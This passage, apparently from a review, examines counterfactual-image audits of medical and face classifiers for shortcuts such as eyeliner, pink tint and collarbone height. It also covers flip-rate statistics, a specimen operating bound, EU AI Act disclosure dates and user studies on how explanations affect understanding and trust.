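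The researchers chose colour for an independent test because they could change it precisely without a generator. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in different directions by a fixed amount, small enough that the images remained plausible, and recorded how each classifier's output changed. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's predicted risk and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

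This is strong evidence that the pink tint affects the classifiers' output. It also suggests that the tint comes from lighting or colour balance, because the test changed the whole image and not just the skin around the lesion. The classifiers would probably give different answers under different lighting, but an average change does not show how many diagnoses would differ.

The test covers only one feature. The researchers could not add an atypical pigment network without changing other things, so the evidence for its role comes from the counterfactuals. They retrained generators and found that the same features varied between the benign and malignant images. Some other features could be tested physically. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes an experiment that compared a classifier's output before and after investigators drew on patients' skin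 with violet surgical ink. The ink changed the predictions of a system approved for use in Europe.

### Eyeliner, collarbones and a panel of experts

Lang and Cole-Lewis's team at Google applied a similar audit to photographs of the outer eye, retinal images and chest X-rays. They trained a classifier, trained a StylEx generator with it to find separate visual attributes, selected the attributes that affected the classifier most, and showed these to a panel.

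The selection started with 5,952 style coordinates. The researchers dropped the first 2,048 because these tended to cause coarse, unrealistic changes. They moved each of the others up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and counted how often the prediction changed by more than 0.15. Across eight classifiers, 42 attributes passed the filter.

The panel had seven members for X-rays, including a radiologist, and eight for eye images, including two ophthalmologists. It also included machine learning engineers, epidemiologists and a specialist in human-computer interaction. Clinicians first described what changed in five animated examples. The social scientists then added their interpretations, with access to the clinicians' notes, and everyone reviewed all the notes before a joint discussion.

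The table shows the main findings. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction | AUC | What raised the prediction | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract (outer eye) | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflex | Known signs |
| Low haemoglobin (outer eye) | 0.79 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign |
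| | | Thicker eyeliner | Confounding by sex and age |
| High blood sugar (outer eye) | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly an eyelid gland disease linked to diabetes |
| | | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Sicker patients had left the programme |
| Smoker (retina) | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure (retina) | 0.78 | Narrower arteries | Known sign |
| Male (retina) | 0.94 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Contradicts earlier research, perhaps due to the dataset |
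| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | Enlarged left heart chamber, wider middle of the chest | Known signs |
| | | Darker image | Perhaps more bedside X-rays of sicker patients |

The researchers wanted classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, so that there would be something worth explaining, but two of the eight reached only about 0.7. The attributes for those two show what a fairly weak classifier responds to, so they may be less informative about the disease.

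The eyeliner example shows why a mixed panel helps. The engineers described the attribute as eye make-up. The medical expert pointed out that women wear more of it and have lower haemoglobin levels on average. The whole panel narrowed the description to black eyeliner, and the social scientists asked whether the effect would hold for darker skin or other colours. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner did raise the predicted probability of "female".

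#### Predicting recorded race from chest X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues studied how well classifiers can predict patients' race from medical images, which radiologists are not trained to do. The Google team later trained a similar classifier on X-rays from a Boston hospital, where patients had stated their race on admission. It distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.96.

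More conspicuous bones, smaller upper lungs and lower collarbones made the model more likely to predict "Black". Denser bones are more conspicuous on an X-ray, and some studies have found that average bone density differs between racial groups. The panel declined to call this a biological difference, because nutrition, environment and other unmeasured factors also affect bones. Large upper lungs can be a sign of chronic lung disease, but doctors may screen Black patients for it less often, so the recorded rates are unreliable.

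The height of the collarbones may reflect how the hospital took the X-rays. Collarbones appear higher in bedside X-rays, which pass through the patient from front to back, than in standard ones, which pass from back to front. In this dataset, 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays were bedside images, compared with 75.9% of White patients', which matches the direction of the attribute. The panel had expected the opposite because Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates.

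In all the other groups combined, 75.1% of the images were taken at the bedside. A classifier given only the type of each X-ray would reach an AUC of about 0.53. The type of X-ray can therefore explain only a tiny part of the audited classifier's performance, though the collarbones may well be a shortcut.

#### Why the panel proposed hypotheses

Lang and Cole-Lewis sort findings into four categories, none of which they call a cause: known associations, associations in the clinical literature that may need more statistical work, new associations, and probable confounding or bias.

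If thickening the eyeliner in an image raises the classifier's prediction of low haemoglobin, that shows how the classifier responds to the edit, but it provides no evidence about patients, since make-up does not cause anaemia. To understand why eyeliner and low haemoglobin go together, the panel needed information about who was in the dataset and how the images were taken.

A pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, as does high blood sugar, so the medical experts expected a thicker ring to raise the model's prediction, but it lowered it. Researchers who knew the dataset then recalled that the screening programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who stayed were relatively healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this. But the panel proposed this explanation only after seeing the result, and a test on patients from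 a different programme would be more convincing.

### Swapping parts of a heart

Clinicians can also choose the edit themselves. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that replaces part of one patient's heart scan with the same part from another patient. The user selects the left chamber, the muscle around it, the right chamber or any combination. The tool aligns the centres of the old and new parts and copies the pixels. Users can also restrict the donors, for example to patients of a similar age.

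The researchers tested the method on a classifier that predicts high blood pressure from MRI videos. Its accuracy was 87%, but its AUC was only 0.65. Of 100 scans, the classifier assigned 21 to the high blood pressure group and 79 to the other. Swapping parts between every pair of scans from opposite groups, in both directions and with all seven combinations of parts, produced 23,226 new scans.

Replacing more parts changed more predictions, as the researchers expected, but replacing only the muscle changed none. This is odd because a thick left heart muscle is one of the first things doctors look for in severe high blood pressure. The finding would be serious if it meant the classifier did not use the muscle.

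A paediatric cardiologist saw another explanation. The muscle encloses the chamber, so changing one without the other produces a heart that could not exist. The cardiologist said of the altered scans, "that's not what a real person looks like". The automatic segmentation program still labelled the parts of such hearts correctly, so the researchers' check missed the problem.

The evaluation involved only two experts, a cardiologist and a data scientist who had recently moved from brain to heart imaging, in three meetings of about an hour each. Both found the tool easier to interpret than existing methods. The cardiologist's objection follows from anatomy, so it doesn't depend on the number of participants. Making the scans more plausible would require changing the surrounding tissue too, which would make it harder to attribute a new prediction to the part the user chose.

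### What experts notice and what they may read into an image

The cardiologist's objection is a good reason to involve experts, but experts don't always notice when an image is artificial, as Ilanchezian and colleagues found with retinal photographs. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism* (2022), nine physicians, none of whom had heard of GANs, did not do significantly better than chance at telling synthetic maps of blood flow in the heart from real ones.

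*Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (2026) includes the side-by-side comparison that the retinal study lacked. Medical students and doctors see two X-rays of the same patient, one real and one altered to show a different condition, and have to identify the real one. In another task, they propose a treatment plan for an X-ray without knowing whether it is real.

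Experts can also find a familiar explanation too easily. The Google panel could explain why a thicker corneal ring should raise the prediction and, later, why it should lower it. The only visible change in the chest X-rays was that they were darker, but the paper calls them overexposed in one passage and underexposed in another. Labels like these can make an uncertain observation sound like an established medical fact.

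Experts may never be able to label some features. The Google panel discussed only 15 of the 42 attributes in detail. An expert had chosen these partly because they were clear and the change looked physiologically plausible, which favoured attributes that already made medical sense. For some of the others, experts could see that the image changed but couldn't say how. DeGrave and colleagues likewise warn that their readers may have missed patterns peculiar to AI. DeGrave's dissertation gives the example of classifiers that can tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which ophthalmologists find difficult. Researchers have only partly explained how the classifiers do it.

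Blinding gave the dermatology audit some protection against experts seeing what they expected. The dermatologists did not know which image the classifier had labelled malignant, or which classifier a pair came from. They found that ModelDerm treated dark pigment differently from the other classifiers and that two classifiers responded to the pink tint in opposite ways, which the colour test confirmed. If they had only been looking for textbook signs of melanoma, they should have reported much the same for all five classifiers. Blinding does less to prevent experts from misnaming features, since a reader who expects an atypical pigment network may see one in any irregular patch.

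To measure how often experts see medically sound features that a classifier didn't learn, auditors could mix in pairs of original and counterfactual images from a classifier trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses. Any such features that experts found in those pairs would probably come from the experts or the image generator. Auditors could also ask experts to write down which way a feature should push the prediction before revealing which way it does.

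People without medical training would not have recognised the impossible heart or known that a blue-white veil is a warning sign. But they could have spotted the eyeliner, the hair and the pink tint, which were among the clearest candidates for shortcuts. In an audit, they could describe such changes first, and clinicians could then decide whether the changes should matter.

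## From counterfactuals to a statement of operating bounds

Del Ser and colleagues want counterfactuals to show users the limits within which an audited model "works as usual". One altered image that changes the output does not establish such a limit. An auditor who wants to warn users about blond men, for example, has to show that the hair, rather than something else in the picture, caused the change, and measure how often this happens, preferably on real photographs as well as generated ones.

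### Checking which change mattered

Suppose a face-editing model adds a smile whenever it turns hair blond, because the blond people in its training photographs smiled more. If the audited classifier responds to smiles, its prediction will change and the auditor will attribute the change to hair color. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* warns that it can be difficult to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's tendencies or a side effect of the search.

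This is a problem of faithfulness. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) defines a counterfactual's faithfulness as the degree to which it is consistent with what the classifier has learned about the data. Auditors cannot check this directly, because the purpose of the audit is to find out what the classifier has learned, so they have to use indirect controls.

The simplest control is to make the changes separately. In this invented example, an auditor applies four edits to the same 200 photographs of men:

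| Edit | Changed predictions |
|---|---|
| Redrawn by the generator, with no attribute changed | 4 |
| Blond hair, which also brings a smile | 30 |
| Smile only | 28 |
| Blond hair, with the original mouth pasted back in | 6 |

The smile is the better explanation. The top row matters because generators reproduce photographs only approximately, so even an unedited copy can change a few predictions. If hair alone and a smile alone had each changed about 6 predictions, but both together had changed 30, the classifier would be responding to the combination, which an audit of single attributes would miss.

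An auditor can also test the whole procedure on a classifier with a planted shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, pasted a copyright tag into the corner of CelebA photographs and varied its opacity according to whether the person was smiling. The counterfactuals for a smile classifier trained on these photographs changed the tag instead of the mouth, so the procedure had found the planted shortcut.

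Some methods fail such a test. Bender and Morik trained a classifier to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background also indicated the correct answer in 98% of the training pictures, and the classifier relied almost entirely on the background. ACE, the method that filters an adversarial attack through a diffusion model, did not produce a single counterfactual that also worked on a second network trained to imitate the classifier. An auditor who had used only ACE might have missed the classifier's reliance on the background.

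Repeating the audit with another generator partly guards against this. On the blond-hair classifier described earlier, the success rates of five methods ranged from 12% to 92%, so a flip rate depends on the generator as well as the classifier. Agreement between two generators is stronger evidence if they were trained on different photographs, since two generators trained on CelebA might both add the smile. The reverse control is to keep the generator and change the classifier, as Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser did when they retrained their classifier without blond women.

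With real photographs, the auditor can test the classifier without a generator. The auditor can photograph the same person before and after a change, as Jeanneret and colleagues did with a frown, or compare the classifier's errors on existing photographs of blond and dark-haired men. Before-and-after pairs isolate the change better, but they take more work and usually involve few people. Existing photographs are plentiful, but the two groups may also differ in age, pose or hair length.

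### Removing a shortcut to test the finding

Retraining provides another check. If a feature really is a shortcut, a classifier that learns to ignore it should do better on the cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Bender and colleagues do this with a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation:

1. Generate a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Have a "teacher", who can be a person, compare the two images and decide whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
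3. If it has not, add the counterfactual to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

For example, the classifier may change its answer when the copyright tag fades, even though the teacher sees the same expression in both images. The altered image then goes back into the training data with its original label, and the classifier learns to ignore the tag.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of success here. One task was to classify follicles, the small sacs that hold egg cells, in images of rat ovaries. Biologists distinguish "primordial" from "growing" follicles by the cell layers around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The dataset has 776 small primordial, 459 large growing, 155 large primordial and 117 small growing follicles. A classifier that used only size would classify 82% of them correctly.

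The researchers therefore calculate the accuracy in each of the four groups and average the results. The classifier that uses only size would get two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, so its average would be 50%. The table shows this measure before and after the correction. The "best alternative" is the best of four other correction methods, all of which received labels showing which images contained the shortcut.

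| Task | Shortcut | Before | Best alternative | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells in tissue | Hospital that made the slide | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

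To check whether the improvement came simply from having more training images, the researchers also added images that did not target the classifier's weaknesses, generated by the same diffusion model. This raised the smile classifier's score to 63.1% and left the scores for hair, tissue and follicles unchanged. The counterfactuals also changed as expected, from altering the size of the follicle before the correction to altering the cells inside it afterwards.

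These results are only partly relevant to an audit, because in most of the experiments the teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut. An auditor who had such a network could just compare the audited model with it. People also worked well as teachers, but the researchers tested this only on the squares. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

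The results depended heavily on the counterfactual method. Those in the table come from SCE. With ACE, the smile classifier improved almost as much, to 79.4%, but the square and tissue classifiers did not improve. With DiME, the tissue classifier's score fell from 55.3% to 48.4%. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence against a finding, since the generator may have caused the failure.

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted in a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. They used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in a foundation model's embeddings. The most active direction in these pictures, "trains", was uninformative about the classifier's decisions. They instead ranked directions by the number of "verified" flips, which are edits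 that change the classifier's prediction and demonstrably move the intended direction.

This ranking revealed graffiti, a shortcut other researchers had already reported for freight cars, and rail tracks, a new shortcut with 40 verified flips. One round of correction for the tracks raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a small absolute gain that removed about a fifth of the remaining error.

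The example also shows how a correct finding can lead to a misleading warning. The pictures showed that the direction labelled "tracks" stood for a central view down a track receding into the distance, not for rails anywhere in the image. A warning about pictures with rails would have covered far too many photographs. Verification would not have caught this, because it confirms only that the intended direction moved, not that its label is right.

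### Counting flips in Two4Two

A flip rate is easiest to interpret when the auditor controls every detail of the picture. Sixt and colleagues created Two4Two for this purpose, a program that draws two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs is further in on Peeky than on Stretchy. In a narrow range of positions in between, the legs aren't enough to identify the animal.

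The researchers then linked two more attributes, block shape and colour, to the class. When the leg position was clear, Peekies tended to have cubic blocks and Stretchies rounded ones. When it was ambiguous, block shape did not help to indicate the class, but Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

Because the program draws each picture from a list of settings, the researchers could change one setting and keep all the others exactly the same. They recorded how often the classifier's prediction changed and how far its score moved. They also fitted a straight line to the changes:

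Δscore = β · Δattribute + error

R² = 1 − (variance of the error)/(variance of Δscore)

R² is close to 1 if changing the attribute moves the score in a consistent direction, and close to 0 if the direction is random.

| Changed attribute | Changed predictions | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Colour of the animal | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
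| Shape of the blocks | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Colour of the background | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

Only R² clearly distinguishes the shape of the blocks from the irrelevant bending of the body, because their flip rates are nearly the same. All the reported percentages are multiples of 0.02, which would fit a sample of 5,000 images. If that was the sample size, shape changed 196 predictions and bending changed 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

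Irrelevant edits can change predictions because some images lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any disturbance will push them across it. An auditor can use the finding about colour to warn users specifically about red Peekies and blue Stretchies. A warning about particular backgrounds would be useless, because the same change of background pushes some images towards one class and some towards the other. Telling users not to rely on scores close to zero would make more sense.

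R² can also miss effects, because it measures only a straight-line relationship across all the images. If a feature raises the score in one group and lowers it in another, as hair sometimes did in the melanoma audit, the two effects can cancel out. An auditor who suspects this should calculate R² separately for each group.

To measure what their own counterfactuals changed, Sixt and colleagues trained another network to predict the settings from a picture and applied it to rows of counterfactuals from the invertible classifier. On average, leg position changed by 0.662 within a row, block shape by 0.624 and the animal's colour by 0.440. The background changed by 0.045, which was enough to mislead some people in their user study. So even a generator that is part of the classifier can produce side effects. How much a feature changes is also a poor guide to its importance, since shape changed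 more than colour but influenced the score less.

### From a count to a rate

Suppose an auditor changes the hair of 200 men from dark to blond, and 30 predictions change to "woman". The auditor counts only images in which people still see a man, for the reasons given earlier. The flip rate is 15%, but another 200 men would probably give a slightly different figure. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

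(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.15, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 10.7% to 20.6%.

This calculation assumes 200 independent anchors. If the auditor had made ten versions of each of 20 photographs, and all ten versions of a photograph tended to give the same result, the effective sample size would be closer to 20. With three flips in 20, the rate would still be 15%, but the interval would run from 5.2% to 36.0%.

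To better estimate the effect of blond hair itself, the auditor should also subtract the effect of an irrelevant edit. Say changing the wall behind the same 200 men flips 8 predictions, and 5 of these men are also among the 30 whose predictions flipped with the hair edit. Then 25 men's predictions flip only under the hair edit, and 3 only under the wall edit. The difference is (25 − 3)/200, or 11 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 16 points.

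The 200 men must be different from those on whom the auditor discovered the problem. The attribute search described earlier tries about 5,000 edits per anchor, so it can show that at least one plausible edit changes the prediction, but not how often a particular edit does. The auditor has to choose the edit first, then apply it unchanged to new anchors. Testing many edits also produces false alarms. If 13 attributes have no effect and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 49%, assuming the tests are independent.

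A rate of 15% may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for controlling access to a building, so the auditor and the organisation using the model should agree on a tolerable rate in advance. If they choose 5%, the condition belongs outside the operating bounds because the whole interval lies above that limit. If they choose 15%, the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs more anchors.

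### A specimen bound

An operating bound based on this invented audit could read as follows:

> A person should check the answer "woman" whenever the photograph shows someone with blond hair. The auditors took 200 random passport-style photographs of dark-haired men aged 18 to 60 whom version 3 of the classifier had labelled correctly. When they changed only the hair, to blond, the classifier labelled 30 of the men "woman" (15%, 95% interval 10.7% to 20.6%), although viewers still saw a man. Changing the wall behind the men had this effect in 8 cases. The classifier also got 21 of 150 unedited photographs of blond men wrong (14%, interval 9.3% to 20.5%), compared with 3 of 150 photographs of dark-haired men. The auditors did not test long hair, hats, side views or men over 60.

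The instruction comes first because many users will read no further. It concerns the answer "woman" because the audit found that error, and it describes something users can see for themselves. The photographs of blond men show that the problem also occurs in real images, not only in generated ones. The version number matters because retraining can remove the weakness or introduce others.

Gradual conditions, such as the whiter sky in Del Ser and colleagues' cathedral example, are harder to describe. An auditor could whiten the sky in ten steps and report the flip rate at each, but a user taking a photograph wouldn't know which sky corresponds to "step 6". The auditor would have to translate the steps into conditions that users recognise, such as light cloud or a completely overcast sky, and then check the translation with photographs taken in that weather.

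### What EU law will require providers to disclose

The EU's AI Act will require some of this information for high-risk systems, which include systems used in recruitment and many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what providers must include in the instructions for deployers, the organisations that use such a system. Providers must state the accuracy for which they have tested the system and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for specific groups of people and specify what the input data should look like.

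The specimen bound would fit these headings well because it names a circumstance that affects accuracy, the group affected and the kind of photograph the audit covered. Article 13 does not require counterfactuals, and providers can also find such circumstances by testing on ordinary data. Once an audit has confirmed a weakness, though, the provider knows about it and would probably find it hard to justify leaving it out.

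These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

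Many systems already on the market before the relevant date will escape the duty for longer, because these rules generally apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Separate rules cover systems for public authorities. A company could start selling a skin cancer classifier in July 2028 and continue selling the same model without the disclosures. If retraining the classifier to remove a shortcut counted as a significant change, the company might have reason to leave the shortcut in place.

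### Why finding no flips does not certify a model

One ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Proving that there is none is much harder, even for a single edit. If an edit changes no predictions in 200 anchors, the highest rate r that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies:

(1 − r)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a rate of about 1.5%. A shortcut does not affect people at random, so this rate could mean that the model fails consistently for a small group. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 anchors without a flip.

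More anchors do not help with edits that the generator cannot make. The face editor with 13 attributes has no setting for hats, scars or poor lighting, so an audit that uses it provides no evidence about them. The same is true of unusual cases. C-VCE avoided them, and Bender and colleagues tend to exclude them by moving along each direction only as far as the data support.

Combinations cause a similar problem. Testing all 8,192 on-or-off combinations of the 13 attributes on 200 anchors each would require more than 1.6 million images. An auditor can test the combinations that users are most likely to encounter, but a model could pass these tests and still fail on an untested combination. If the model passes, an honest report would therefore list the edits the auditor tried, the number of anchors for each and the highest failure rate consistent with the results.

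## What counterfactuals do to non-experts' understanding and trust

A warning about blond hair or white skies is useful only if it changes how readers rely on the model. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser expected realistic counterfactuals to have this effect on non-experts but did not test it. Other researchers have tested related explanations on people, with conflicting results, partly because they measured different things.

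People shown counterfactuals for a skin cancer classifier, for example, may find the images helpful (satisfaction) or say that they trust the classifier (stated trust). They may be able to predict its answer for a new photograph or name the features it uses (understanding). They may also accept its answers when it is right and reject them when it is wrong (calibrated trust). People can have any of these without the others. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) makes a similar distinction and cites a survey that found inconsistent results across such measures.

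Measuring calibrated trust requires two numbers. In a hypothetical example, two groups each make 300 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a model that is right in 200 cases and wrong in 100.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 140 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 50 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Followed the advice overall | 63% | 82% |
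| Made the correct decision | 63% | 65% |

With explanations, people follow the advice much more often and make slightly better decisions. But their trust is less well calibrated, because they now follow right advice only 10 percentage points more often than wrong advice, down from 20 without explanations. A researcher who measured only how often people followed the advice would report a large gain in trust and miss the worse calibration.

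### Predicting a pneumonia classifier

Mertes and colleagues tested GANterfactual on 118 people they recruited online, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw the pneumonia classifier's decisions explained by either counterfactuals or saliency maps from one of two common methods, LIME or LRP. LIME highlights the patches of an image that matter most to the decision, and LRP traces the output back through the network to colour individual pixels. Participants used a slider to fade from the X-ray to the counterfactual, or to the same X-ray with its saliency map.

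For each of 12 X-rays, participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's, and then learned its actual diagnosis. The researchers asked for both diagnoses because people in a pilot study had often projected their own reasoning onto the classifier.

The table shows the advantage of counterfactuals as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Values of 0.8 or more usually count as large.

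| Outcome | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's decisions | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Confidence in detecting pneumonia with such explanations | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Stated trust | 0.58 | Not significant (p = 0.07) |

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, calls this study the strongest evidence for explanations of this kind. It also states that counterfactuals significantly outperformed both saliency methods on every measure, including trust, but the study found no significant difference in trust between counterfactuals and LIME. The review is about clinicians, whereas nearly all the study's participants were laypeople.

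The largest effect, on predicting the classifier's decisions, may be partly an artefact, because participants could use the slider while they made their predictions. If moving it made the lungs cloudier, the classifier had probably labelled the original healthy, since the counterfactual is supposed to belong to the opposite class. Participants could work out the answer this way without learning anything that would help with another X-ray. The answer is harder to infer from saliency maps. Even so, in a study of saliency maps, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) withheld the explanations during the test phase so that participants couldn't infer the answers from them.

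The descriptions are better evidence of understanding. After the 12 images, participants wrote down what they thought the classifier relied on. They scored points for naming cloudiness as a sign of pneumonia and clarity as a sign of health. People who had seen saliency maps often named body parts instead, such as the abdomen or the spine. But the scoring assumed that the classifier used cloudiness, as its training labels suggested. A participant who noticed that it used a shortcut would have scored nothing for saying so, though an auditor would want to know.

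#### Trust in a classifier that is wrong half the time

Mertes and colleagues chose six X-rays that the classifier got right and six that it got wrong, to test whether people could predict its mistakes. The classifier's accuracy was 91.7%, so a random set of 12 would have included only about one mistake.

The choice of images makes the trust ratings hard to interpret. The classifier did no better than chance on these 12 images, so a high rating would be a mistake here, though a fairly high one would be reasonable for the full test set. Participants learned what the classifier had decided, but the paper does not mention telling them the true diagnosis. Most of them couldn't read an X-ray, so they probably had little idea how often the classifier was wrong. Their trust may have reflected only how clear the explanation seemed.

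Mertes and colleagues raise a similar doubt. The LIME group understood the classifier less well than the counterfactual group but trusted it about as much, which suggests that the LIME group's trust was not justified.

The study also had no group without explanations, so we don't know whether counterfactuals raised trust or LRP lowered it. The LRP group was angrier and less relaxed than the counterfactual group, so a bad experience with the heatmaps could explain some of the difference in trust. Saliency maps are also a weak baseline. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of them and found that they often didn't affect people's performance and sometimes made it worse.

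More encouragingly, the counterfactual group was more confident in its predictions of the classifier's decisions, but only when those predictions were correct. The leak could also explain this, since people who worked out the answer from the slider would have had good reason to be confident.

### Finding the features a classifier uses

Sixt and colleagues gave people a task much closer to an audit. Participants had to decide which of five features mattered to the classifier that tells the abstract animals Peeky and Stretchy apart. The researchers had measured each feature's effect on the classifier, so they could mark the answers right or wrong. They also preregistered the study, fixing their main hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data.

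They recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192, after excluding those who had copied and pasted answers or seriously misunderstood the task. Of these, 62 saw rows of counterfactuals whose scores changed step by step. Another 71 saw only the classifier's output, shown as a grid of 50 ordinary images in five columns, from "very certain" Peekies to "very certain" Stretchies. The other 59 saw "concepts", highlighted regions that correspond to patterns inside the network.

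| Feature | Mattered to the classifier | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Colour of the background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| **Average** | | **84.5%** | **80.8%** |

The averages did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). People who saw the concepts were right 32.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

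The averages were similar, but results for individual features differed in both directions. Counterfactuals helped people notice the animal's legs and colour, but made them more likely to think that the background mattered. These three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, although the researchers had not preregistered these comparisons.

The counterfactuals changed the background's colour very slightly, which probably explains nearly all of this group's mistakes about the background. In their written answers, 29 people reported no change in the background and 21 noticed one. Of those 21, 12 concluded that the background mattered, and only about 13 people in the whole group made that mistake. The other nine decided that the change was too small to matter. They were right here, but the same reasoning would fail for a classifier that responds strongly to a slight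 change.

Many participants also expected a relevant feature to separate the classes perfectly. One wrote that if colour mattered, all the Peekies would be one colour and all the Stretchies another. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Readers of an audit could likewise dismiss a warning about blond hair because they have seen the classifier classify a blond man correctly.

#### Was the grid too good?

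The grid is much easier to produce than counterfactuals because it needs only ordinary images and the model's scores, with no generator. An auditor who wants to use counterfactuals should therefore show that people learn something from them that they don't learn from the grid.

But the study may have favoured the grid. Every feature linked to the class in the data also influenced the classifier, and neither of the unrelated features did. People could therefore find the right answers by looking for differences between the columns, without learning anything specific to the classifier. If the classifier had ignored the shape of the blocks, rounded blocks would still have been more common among the Stretchies, and the grid would have misled people into thinking that shape mattered. A good counterfactual would have left the shape unchanged. The study did not include a case like this, where counterfactuals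 should have an advantage.

Showing people which features do not matter might prevent mistakes like the one about the background. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) tested "alterfactual" explanations, which change irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping the model's decision the same. The classifier told ankle boots from sneakers, and an alterfactual might completely change a boot's colour. People understood the classifier's individual decisions better with alterfactuals than with counterfactuals. For Two4Two, an alterfactual could turn a red background blue and show that the classifier gives the same answer.

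#### Knowing about a bias and accepting it

Sixt and colleagues considered asking participants whether the model was fit for deployment. But in pilot studies, people judged a model fit even when they knew it was biased, so their answers would not have shown whether they had found the bias.

The judgement may have been reasonable, because a biased classifier of cartoon animals harms nobody. People might be stricter about a model that diagnoses cancer. But the finding shows that understanding a model's weakness doesn't necessarily make people less willing to use it. Auditors may have to explain what a weakness means for the decision in question, as well as show that it exists.

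### Explanations that make mistakes look right

People can also become more forgiving of a model's mistakes once they see an explanation. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website that tries to recognise people's sketches. Some users saw other people's drawings of the object they had tried to draw, such as an avocado. Others saw similar drawings of different objects, such as pears or potatoes. The drawings of different objects resemble counterfactuals because they show what the program might have confused with the user's sketch, but they are not altered versions of that sketch.

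When the program failed to recognise a sketch, users who saw drawings of the same object felt they understood the program better and rated it as more capable. Comparisons with other objects did not always have this effect. Cai and colleagues suggest that these comparisons sometimes surprised users by exposing the program's limits. If so, this is not a weakness for an auditor, who would want users to think less of a program that can't tell an avocado from a potato. The study measured only users' impressions of the program, so it cannot show whether those impressions became more accurate.

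*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments with 349 people in total. People judged a classifier's mistakes to be more correct when they came with similar examples as explanations. They also trusted the classifier less once its error rate rose above about 4%. The ratings in the pneumonia study are even stranger by comparison, since that classifier was wrong about half the X-rays. The likely reason is that few people can spot a misread X-ray, whereas anyone can spot a misread handwritten digit.

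#### Following wrong advice about insulin

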